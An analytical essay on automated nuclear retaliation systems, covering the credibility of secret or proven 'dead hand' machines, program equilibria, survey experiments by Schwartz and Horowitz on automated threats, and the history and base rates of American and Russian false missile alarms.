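If Bagwell's prediction had held, commitment would have disappeared from every row except the top one. Instead, the second movers mostly believed what they saw, and the first movers learned to expect this. But this took practice, and most first movers did not commit in the first round with a 10 per cent error. A nuclear crisis is much more like a first round than a tenth round. The errors also came from numbered chips that the players drew from an urn, so a first mover could not deliberately send a false signal the way a government with a secret override could.

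### Secret machines

In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has switched on its doomsday machine but is waiting a few days to announce it. Before it does, an American general who doesn't know about the machine sends his bombers to attack. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, admires the machine as "completely credible, and convincing", and is appalled that anyone kept it secret. The Soviet leaders' secrecy has led to the worst cell of the table, where the machine is real and the attacker acts as if it weren't.

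An earlier announcement might not have saved them. The general attacks without the president's permission because he believes Communists are tampering with America's drinking water. The announcement would have deterred him only if it had convinced him personally.

The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter either. Western satellites recorded the 1984 flight test, but nobody had told the observers what was being tested, so it demonstrated very little. The secrecy mattered little if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. But if they built it, at great expense, to deter an American strike on Moscow, they needed to tell the Americans about it. The officials who discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s evidently understood this, since their plan included a warning to the adversary.

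The Americans might still have suspected something, and suspicion can be enough to deter an attack. In the worked example, an attacker who is certain that no human would retaliate holds back if it sees more than a 9 per cent chance of an unstoppable machine. If it already sees a 5 per cent chance of human retaliation, about a 4 per cent chance of such a machine is enough. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might deliberately leave the matter vague, much as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. This would avoid some of the reputational damage and risk of escalation that an explicit announcement would bring. They say that an adversary must at minimum see a non-zero chance that the machine is on, though a chance of one in a million would not deter the attacker in the worked example.

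However, if an adversary believes that a government could benefit from being suspected of having the machine without building it, the adversary will suspect a bluff. The suspicion that the machine exists lasts longer when the government has a visible reason of its own to want one. American planners who knew how much Soviet leaders feared decapitation had grounds to suspect a dead hand, whatever Moscow said or didn't say. A country with many submarines at sea and little fear of decapitation would find it harder to arouse the same suspicion.

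### What would count as proof

A government that wants its adversary to do more than suspect that the machine is in charge could demonstrate it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest some kind of test. A test could show that the sensors, computer and missiles work together, but it would be little evidence that the machine was on a year later, and it would not reveal an override that nobody used during the test.

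Public statements can help if leaders face a political penalty for breaking their word. In the two-move game, cancelling the response saves the defender 50, so the penalty would have to be above 50 to make the statement believable. Voters are less likely to punish a leader for sparing them a second wave of missiles than for backing down over a blockade.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the opposite problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would *not* use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish "tying hands", which makes breaking a promise costly, from a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes it very difficult or impossible. An unstoppable machine would be a foreclosure guarantee, but an adversary who can't inspect it has only the other country's word that it can't be stopped. Patell and Guest also note that a country's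 intentions can change with its leaders. A new president could secretly order engineers to add an override, so even good proof that the machine was unstoppable could go out of date.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that private statements can also make threats more credible. A government might tell an adversary's officials more in private than it would say publicly, and the adversary could back down privately. But a private bluff is easier to deny later.

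An adversary may put more trust in what its own spies have found, which is presumably why a government that wanted to bluff would try to leak false documents to them. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but real agencies would struggle to confirm that there was no override, since only a few people need to know about one. Even people who have studied Perimeter disagree about whether it could launch by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as automatic and largely irrevocable, while the documents that Podvig cites suggest that a crew would have made the decision.

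### Programs that read each other

An owner could in theory avoid all this by letting the adversary read the machine's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. He called the solutions to these games program equilibria.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round between people, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect. Suppose instead that both players submit this program to choose for them: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both players get 3.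 If either player submitted a different program, the other's would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

Only the defender needs to submit a program for this arrangement to deter an attack. The program launches a retaliatory strike after any attack and accepts no further instructions, and the attacker reads it before deciding whether to attack. The attacker therefore doesn't have to rely on spies, who might misreport what the program does, and would see any cancel command in the code.

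Hammond and colleagues list this sort of transparency as one way AI agents might come to trust one another, but say that it has yet to find practical applications. In the mathematical game, the program that a player submits is always the program that plays. An adversary inspecting a missile base would have to establish that the code it was shown was the code the computer ran, that the owner would not replace it later, and that nobody could cut the power. Cryptographic methods can, in principle, prove that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing everything about the program, but they can't prove that nobody is ready to disconnect the computer.

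How much an inspector could learn also depends on the type of program. An expert could check a short list of fixed rules line by line but would learn much less from a machine-learning system that its own designers could not fully explain.

### Proof that helps the attacker

The greater obstacle is that an owner has strong reason not to let an enemy read the code. It would show which sensors the machine relies on, how strong a signal it needs, and how long it waits before launching. An attacker could use this to keep its strike below the threshold, or to destroy the sensors or cut the links in an order that prevents a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers might disable a country's retaliation before a first strike, or that a third party might set off a machine to start a war between its enemies. Reading the code would make either easier.

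Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the machine is real and unstoppable. The owner then reveals enough about the machine to raise this to 95 per cent, but the same details give the attacker some chance of disabling it before it retaliates.

| What the attacker has seen | Chance that the machine is real | Chance of disabling it | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0% | 20% |
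| Details that help a little | 95% | 10% | 86% |
| Details that help a lot | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Details that give the machine away | 95% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, proof halves the deterrent. A 9 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker in the worked example, so the owner gains nothing from proof in any row and has taken a serious risk. Proof matters more against an attacker who fears being struck first, since deterring that attacker took a 55 per cent chance of retaliation in an earlier example. But that attacker has the strongest reason to look for a way to disable the machine.

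This is much less of a problem for submarines. A navy can let the world watch a missile submarine leave port and fire a test missile without revealing where it will go next, which an attacker would need to know to destroy it. With an unstoppable machine, the evidence that nobody can cancel it is in its wiring and code, which an attacker would also need to study to defeat it.

A government can instead confirm that it has such a system but keep the details secret, which is roughly what Russia has done. Its adversaries know that some form of dead hand exists, but they can't tell whether a crew still makes the final decision. As long as that's true, they will estimate the same chance of retaliation with or without the crew. A government that secretly removed the crew would therefore gain no deterrence, and would lose the only people who could notice that an alarm was false.

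## What experiments show about automated nuclear threats

There is no historical record of a government using an automatic launch system to threaten another, so the most direct evidence comes from three survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz. They asked people in Britain how their country should respond to such a threat from Russia. The researchers expected an automatic threat to work better than one under human control, because a leader who hands the decision to a computer can no longer back down. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as one they had expected.

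### The invasion of Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia, which still has a large nuclear arsenal, has invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it.

In the experiment's scenario, Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because people might not believe a threat of all-out attack in any form. The rest of the scenario had two versions.

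- In the human version, Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to the Russian military.
- In the automated version, Putin has also announced that the response would be "completely automated". Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". The agencies confirm the order and also confirm that the system is on.

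The threat here is to use nuclear weapons first to keep conquered territory. Sceptics of nuclear coercion think threats like this usually fail because nobody believes them, so automation could make them much more credible. It might add less credibility to a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack on a country's own cities, because most people already expect that retaliation.

The two versions also differ in more than whether a person or a machine decides to launch. In the automated version, Putin makes an extra announcement and has a working system, which alone may make him seem more determined. A fairer comparison might have had him take an equally drastic step that left people in charge, such as giving launch authority to officers in the field.

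Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. Each person first read a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and then read one of the two versions. The third survey, in October 2024, went to 117 members of parliament, who read both versions in random order, because comparing each person's two answers helps when the sample is so small. About 67 per cent of these MPs were Labour, compared with 61 per cent of the House of Commons.

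Schwartz and Horowitz measured the threat's credibility by asking respondents how likely Russia would be to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. They also asked how far respondents supported Britain joining in such strikes, and they call a threat more effective if it lowers that support. Respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

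| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated version said a computer would make the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use | Up 12 points | Up | No significant change |
| Effect on support for crossing Putin's line | Down | No significant change | Down 9 points |
| Effect on the expected chance of an accident | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

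### The public

In the 2023 survey, automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also increased strong opposition to crossing Putin's line, from 10.9 per cent of people in the human version to 20 per cent in the automated one. Even so, support for using missiles or aircraft was between 42 and 47 per cent in the two groups. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's obligation to Estonia and to a suspicion that Putin was bluffing.

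Mentioning nuclear weapons seems to have mattered more than automating them. According to an earlier draft by Schwartz and Horowitz, 54 per cent of people supported crossing the line after the vague warning, compared with 45 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not. The share who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent.

Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that an automated threat would work against Russia by making it seem more dangerous and so increasing support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference between the automated and human threats on any of these measures. People were already alarmed by Russia, and few wanted to disarm, which left little room for an increase.

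Automation also raised the expected chance of an accident happening even if NATO stayed out, by over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this could help the threatener, since a target that fears an accident may back down. But a target can't avoid these accidents by staying out. As with the badly maintained computers discussed earlier, a risk deters only if crossing the line increases it. If the two figures are comparable, automation added about 12 points to the danger of intervening and about 13 to the danger of not intervening, so someone who compared them would have found no new reason to stay out.

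Few respondents probably did this subtraction. Some may also have thought that backing down would end the crisis and get the machine switched off, in which case staying out would reduce the risk of an accident after all. Still, the rise in credibility looks less useful to Russia given the rise in accident risk.

### The members of parliament

MPs gave almost the same estimates for both versions. The last row of the table subtracts the second from the first.

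| Average estimate by MPs | Human version | Automated version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use if it doesn't | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Extra risk from crossing the line | 12.2 points | 10.9 points |

Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. In a group of 117, that is a net change of ten or eleven people. The result is statistically significant (p is about 0.02), but it was one of three comparisons between the two threats. If automation had no effect, the chance that at least one of three independent tests would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level is about 14 per cent. However, Schwartz and Horowitz predicted this result, and the 2023 survey points the same way. It is reasonable to take the result seriously but not to rely on it heavily.

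The MPs' estimates are harder to reconcile with the public's. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments, in which almost 90 per cent of effects were about the same size for elites and the public. Their credibility result seems to be an exception. They suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better and so doubt the threat whether or not it is automated, though they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. They also suggest that MPs may trust a government to test such a system properly before use, which would explain why automation did not make them more worried about accidents. Specialists may not share that trust. In a survey of 85 experts that Schwartz and Horowitz mention, a large majority thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

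### Backing down without believing the threat more

It is odd that more MPs wanted to back down if they didn't think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

One is uncertainty. An MP might give 39 per cent as a best guess for both threats but feel much less sure of it for the machine, which is unfamiliar and can't be reasoned with. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. Similarly, backing down does limited harm, while a nuclear war might do unlimited harm.

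Pascal's wager cannot explain why MPs would respond differently to the two threats. If the possible loss is infinite, a 39 per cent chance of it should make anyone back down, whether the threat comes from Putin or a computer. Being unsure of a probability does not change an ordinary calculation either. An MP who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 19 or 59 per cent faces the same overall chance of attack as one who is sure that it is 39 per cent. Uncertainty explains the difference only if MPs dislike unknown odds in themselves. Many people do, and a politician deciding whether to risk a nuclear war might have more reason than most.

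A simpler possibility is that MPs expected a worse attack from a machine, even if they didn't think an attack more likely. The survey asked about the chance that Russia would use *at least one* nuclear weapon. After one explosion, NATO could try to persuade Putin to stop, but it could not persuade a computer. In the earlier formula, p × C, automation would then have raised C, the loss from retaliation, without changing p. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the difficulty of bargaining with a computer, but as a source of uncertainty about whether Russia would use nuclear weapons.

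Their other explanation is that automation gives politicians a better excuse. An MP could tell voters that nobody had foreseen a computer-controlled nuclear launch, whereas people might have expected Putin to make threats. This explanation fits an MP's job well, and it also fits the odd combination of results, since an excuse can work without making the danger any greater.

Having to answer to voters doesn't explain why the public also became more opposed to intervention in 2023. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute a little over a quarter of that effect to the rise in credibility. Most of it therefore seems to have come from something else, even among people who found the automated threat more believable. Dread of machines might have contributed, as might the belief that a nuclear attack by computer would be harder to stop.

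The explanations have different consequences for a government thinking of building such a system. If the effect depends on novelty, it may fade as people get used to the idea. If it depends on giving foreign politicians an excuse to back down, the threat has to be public, because they can't use the system to justify that to voters who don't know it exists.

An experiment with professionals gives the uncertainty explanation only limited support. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games that CSIS, an American think tank, ran in 2023. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, faced a fictional nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces, and the other knew only that it had some. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But when the rival launched widespread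 conventional attacks, the group facing unknown AI retaliated more forcefully, the opposite of the caution that uncertainty about a machine may produce in MPs. The games were very small, though, and nobody in them had threatened to let a computer launch nuclear weapons.

### How much people believed

In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, intelligence agencies confirm that the automated system is on, a deliberate choice that let the researchers compare strong forms of both threats. The experiment therefore leaves out the difficulty of proving delegation, which would come first in a real crisis. If a government without that confirmation saw a 30 per cent chance that the system was real, and otherwise reacted as participants did to the human threat, the 12-point rise in credibility would shrink to less than 4 points.

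Even with the assurance, many respondents can't have fully believed that the machine would launch. If a computer is certain to launch when NATO crosses the line, and nobody can stop it, the chance of nuclear use is close to 100 per cent, but MPs put it at 39 per cent. Some presumably expected the system to fail, or Putin to switch it off at the last moment. Others may have doubted the agencies, or given their general view of Putin without thinking much about computers. The gap between 39 and 100 per cent is much bigger than any difference that automation made.

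Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that the MPs' answers may show how hard it is to make an automated threat credible. They also suggest from their results that a reasonable non-zero chance of automation may be enough to make a government consider backing down. That may be true, but the surveys are poor evidence for it because they never varied how sure people could be that the system existed. An experiment could vary this quite easily by telling some respondents that the agencies were certain, some that they were divided, and some that they had found nothing.

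Schwartz and Horowitz describe the changes as "meaningful but modest" and say that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch, given the risks. They think a government that was losing a war or feared a decapitation strike would be most tempted to do so.

### Whether an override makes a difference

The 2024 survey of the public dropped the sentence that gave a computer the final decision, as well as the matching sentence about Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz thought the original wording was strong because a real system might well have an override. Respondents were still told that the response would be completely automated.

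Automation also made the threat more credible without that sentence. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report a rise of over 13 points among more than 1,000 members of the public, presumably from this survey. If so, the effect was at least as large as in 2023. Support for crossing the line also fell again, but the fall was no longer significant.

The evidence does not establish that people back down only when the threatener has ruled out human intervention. Effects of similar size can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant result, and the surveys were five months apart. The MPs also read the shorter text, and they did become more willing to back down. To test the point properly, researchers would have to describe a machine with a cancel button to one group and the same machine without the button to another.

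### Surveys and crises

People answering a survey know that no missile will arrive whatever they say. In a real crisis, the threat might make them more frightened or angrier, and nobody knows which emotion would affect their answers more. MPs can influence a British decision more than most people can, but the prime minister would have intelligence briefings, military advice and calls from allies that the survey could not supply. Public opinion would still matter. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments on members of the Israeli parliament, who were more willing to use force when the public supported it.

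The choice of Russia could have pushed the results either way. Russia has a semi-automatic system in its past and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, so people may find it easy to imagine Putin going through with such a threat. But he has made nuclear threats over Ukraine and not carried them out. People might respond quite differently to an automated threat from another country, or to one against a country that Britain had not promised to defend. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

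### What players do when their own weapons are at risk

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, also ran an experiment, this time on the side making the threat. It was a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional state in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour, which later invaded. Some teams learned that the neighbour probably had a cyber weapon that could stop them from launching their nuclear weapons. Others learned that they had such a weapon themselves, and the rest learned both or neither.

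Many of the teams whose weapons were at risk turned to predelegation or automation, sometimes to send the neighbour a signal. One wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so. This trigger is dangerously broad, because a commander might mistake an ordinary network failure for a cyberattack.

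These teams were trying to protect their ability to retaliate, which is also the usual explanation for Perimeter. They saw that a secret dead hand would not deter anyone. The game shows that people will choose automation under pressure, at least when the choice has no real consequences for them. The teams had no live opponents, so we can't tell whether a neighbour would have believed them.

The results for teams with the cyber weapon suggest that relying on such a signal is risky. Of the teams that had the weapon and no weakness of their own, 45 per cent used it in the opening crisis and 82 per cent after the invasion. Every team that used nuclear weapons also had the cyber weapon. Schneider and colleagues think having it made players overconfident. A real government facing a threat like Putin's might also try to disable his computer before crossing the line.

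## How often warning systems are wrong, and what errors cost an automatic system

The survey respondents had to guess how often an automatic system would launch by mistake. American records, many of them secret for decades, allow a better estimate. They include several serious false alarms and more than a hundred lesser alerts. None led to a launch, because people found out in time that there was no attack. An automatic system could have done as well only if its designer had thought to give it the same information.

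### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a newly built American radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up strong echoes. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which handles missile warning for the United States and Canada, received signals indicating with 99.9 per cent certainty a massive Soviet attack, as Wright recounts in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The echoes came from the Moon. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to travel there and back, and the designers had not allowed for echoes from anything so far away, so the 99.9 per cent figure can only have covered the possibilities they had thought of.

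Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on runways and a telephone call that got an engineer out of bed to hear what the radar was showing. It is unclear how long the alarm lasted. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says only that people quickly understood the report was false. A popular book quoted in a Danish chronology, Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, gives twenty minutes but gets the radar's name wrong. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack hard to believe.

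At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Colonel William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. He called again to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but Carter was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, says it took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm the attack.

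NORAD was using its own computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow moved onto the live warning displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, wrote after four months of investigation that the exact failure could not be reproduced, and he did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. It later got a test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

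The alarms of the following summer came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing zeros with twos at random. On 28 May this lasted six seconds. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, the incident lasted 32 minutes. NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault. It recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

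*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, explains how duty officers recognized within minutes that the June warnings were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. There was still some confusion. On 3 June the duty officer at the Pentagon called a high-level conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew that nothing was happening. As standard procedure required, an airborne command post in the Pacific then prepared for take-off, and it took off even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers would have recognized a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

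The last of the four cases involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Officers at a Russian radar station saw something that resembled the Trident II, an American submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The scientists had notified dozens of countries, including Russia, but Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that the notice did not get through. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, describes a few minutes of tension. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket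 Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) is more sceptical, and says officials in Moscow quickly realized the mistake and stood down.

### Counting the lesser alerts

American officers dealt with ambiguous warnings in a series of conferences. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" when a sensor picked up something that needed explaining. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater give the number of conferences over eighteen months.

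| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Most of these were routine conferences about physical events that looked a little like a launch in infrared satellite data, or about changes to the sensors themselves, rather than false alarms in the ordinary sense. The 147 conferences about possible threats, roughly two a week, are closer to what most people would call an alarm. The count leaves out faults in computers and communications equipment, because nobody kept records of those before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought such faults happened two or three times a year.

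Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned the simulated attack and the faulty chip. Another followed an error in October 1979, when a radar on the Oregon coast mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom, who was woken for this conference too, wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The March 1980 conference concerned four real missiles that a Soviet crew fired from near the Kuril Islands as training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

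GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, says officers kept the alarm from reaching that level, so Hart and Goldwater's count of four conferences is probably right.

How often the system was wrong therefore depends on what counts as an error. Officers considered a possible threat about twice a week, and senior commanders did so two or three times a year. There were also 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them, although a few had led bomber crews to start their engines.

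People who examined the same events disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Brown thought there was "no chance" of an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer information. But GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have gone much worse. Brown's "no chance" is hard to accept, because he could not guarantee what frightened people would do. Still, Hart and Goldwater are persuasive that a launch was a long way off in June 1980, since many people would have had to make the same mistake, a safeguard that an automatic system would not have.

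### Why most alarms are false

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will be wrong most of the times it sounds a serious alarm. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives one serious false alarm every ten years. This last figure is kind to the system, given how busy 1979 and 1980 were. Over 10,000 years there would be ten attacks, of which the system would detect 9.9 on average, and 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is then

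9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) = about 1 per cent.

Even if the system detected every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would still be about 1 per cent. Raising that chance substantially would require far fewer false alarms.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Calm, one false alarm in 10 years | 1% |
| Calm, one false alarm in 100 years | 9% |
| Calm, one false alarm in 1,000 years | 50% |
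| Two-week crisis with a 1% chance of attack, false alarms at the usual rate | 72% |
| The same crisis, false alarms ten times as frequent | 21% |

The crisis rows use the first row's warning system. At its usual rate, it has about a 0.4 per cent chance of giving a false alarm in any two weeks. If the chance of a real attack in those two weeks is 1 per cent, an alarm becomes more likely to be real than false. But a crisis probably also brings more false alarms, since forces are moving, crews are on alert and everyone is looking harder. If false alarms are ten times as frequent, an alarm is again more likely to be false than real.

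An officer who knows all this should doubt almost any alarm in peacetime. In 1979 people did, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly relaxed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month. Repeated false alarms can also lead people to ignore a real one. Brown was determined to prevent this, and a State Department adviser complained of "complacency" in the way people handled false alarms.

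A machine could do the same calculation, but someone would have to enter the probability of an attack that week. If the government left it on in peacetime to launch at every serious alarm, about 99 in every 100 launches would be mistakes. The government might instead switch it on only in a crisis, as Soviet officers were supposed to do with Perimeter. Judging by the table, this would be much safer, but between 28 and 79 per cent of launches would still be mistakes.

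### Being afraid of each other's fear

So far we have treated the chance of attack as fixed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked what happens when it depends on how frightened each side is of the other. His example is a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects to be shot.

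Schelling then modelled two countries whose warning systems can miss an attack or report one that is not happening. A country that thinks an attack is likely will act on weaker evidence, and so is more likely to attack by mistake. The other country knows this, so it has more reason to fear an attack and will act on weaker evidence too.

A simple model shows how fear of the other side's mistakes can raise the risk of attack. Suppose each side has a basic 0.5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis, and adds a fraction *b* of whatever chance it thinks the other side has. If the two sides are alike, each has a chance of *x* per cent, where *x* = 0.5 + *bx*, so *x* = 0.5/(1 − *b*). The chance doubles to 1 per cent when *b* is one half, and rises to 5 per cent when *b* is nine-tenths. When *b* reaches 1, there is no stable value, and the chances keep rising as each side reacts to the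 other.

This gives each side a reason to want the other's warning systems to be good. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, seems to have understood this in November 1979, when he wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following summer, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American false alarm could set off a Soviet one. An official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

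Schelling's model also contains an argument for automation. A machine with a fixed threshold would not start acting on weaker evidence as relations got worse. But its owner would probably switch it on at the worst moment, and the adversary would then have to worry about the machine's errors as well. If the machine makes more mistakes than people do, the basic 0.5 per cent goes up on the owner's side while *b* stays the same on the adversary's.

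### When automation would be worth the risk

Suppose that automation cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from *a* to *a′*, and adds a yearly chance *m* of a mistaken launch. If an attack costs *A* and a mistaken launch costs *M*, automation saves (*a* − *a′*) × *A* a year on average and costs *m* × *M*. So it pays only if

*a* − *a′* > *m* × (*M*/*A*).

The fall in the chance of attack has to be bigger than the chance of a mistaken launch multiplied by the ratio of the harm a mistaken launch would do to the harm an attack would do. If both would start the same war, the ratio is 1, and the fall only has to be bigger than the chance of a mistaken launch. The rule slightly favors automation because it leaves out the harm the machine's retaliation would do if deterrence failed.

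If an attack would otherwise come once in 1,000 years on average, automation could at most cut the yearly chance of attack from 0.1 per cent to zero. The next table shows what this limit implies when an attack and a mistaken launch would do equal harm, and how a yearly risk builds up over time. If the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

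| Yearly chance of mistaken launch | Chance over 40 years | Share of deliberate attacks the machine must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | More than there would be |
| 1% | 33% | More than there would be |
| 0.1% | 4% | All of them |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | One in ten |

A system that launched at every serious alarm would be in the top row. The answer changes if deliberate attack is much more likely than once in 1,000 years, and supporters and opponents of automation probably disagree most about that likelihood. If attacks were expected once in 50 years, for instance, a machine with a 1 per cent yearly error rate would break even by preventing half of them.

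The balance is closer in the two-week crisis. A machine that halved the 1 per cent chance of attack would lower it by half a percentage point. If false alarms came at their usual rate, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 0.4 per cent, so automation would remove slightly more risk than it added. If they were ten times as frequent, that chance would be nearly 4 per cent, and automation would be far more dangerous than going without it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

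The 40-year figures assume that the risk stays the same every year. People can usually reduce that risk by learning from mistakes. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site after 1979. After June 1980 it changed the format of its check messages, and bomber crews now usually wait to start their engines until someone has compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. But a government whose machine had launched by mistake would probably not get the chance to improve it.

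### Estimates with people in charge

An automatic system's errors can only be fairly judged against the mistakes people would make. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, tried to estimate the risk of such mistakes. They combined the rate of false alarms with the chance that leaders in Washington or Moscow would take one for a real attack and launch. They also allowed for leaders making this mistake only during a crisis. Their central estimates of the risk are around 1 or 2 per cent a year, with a range from a small fraction of 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

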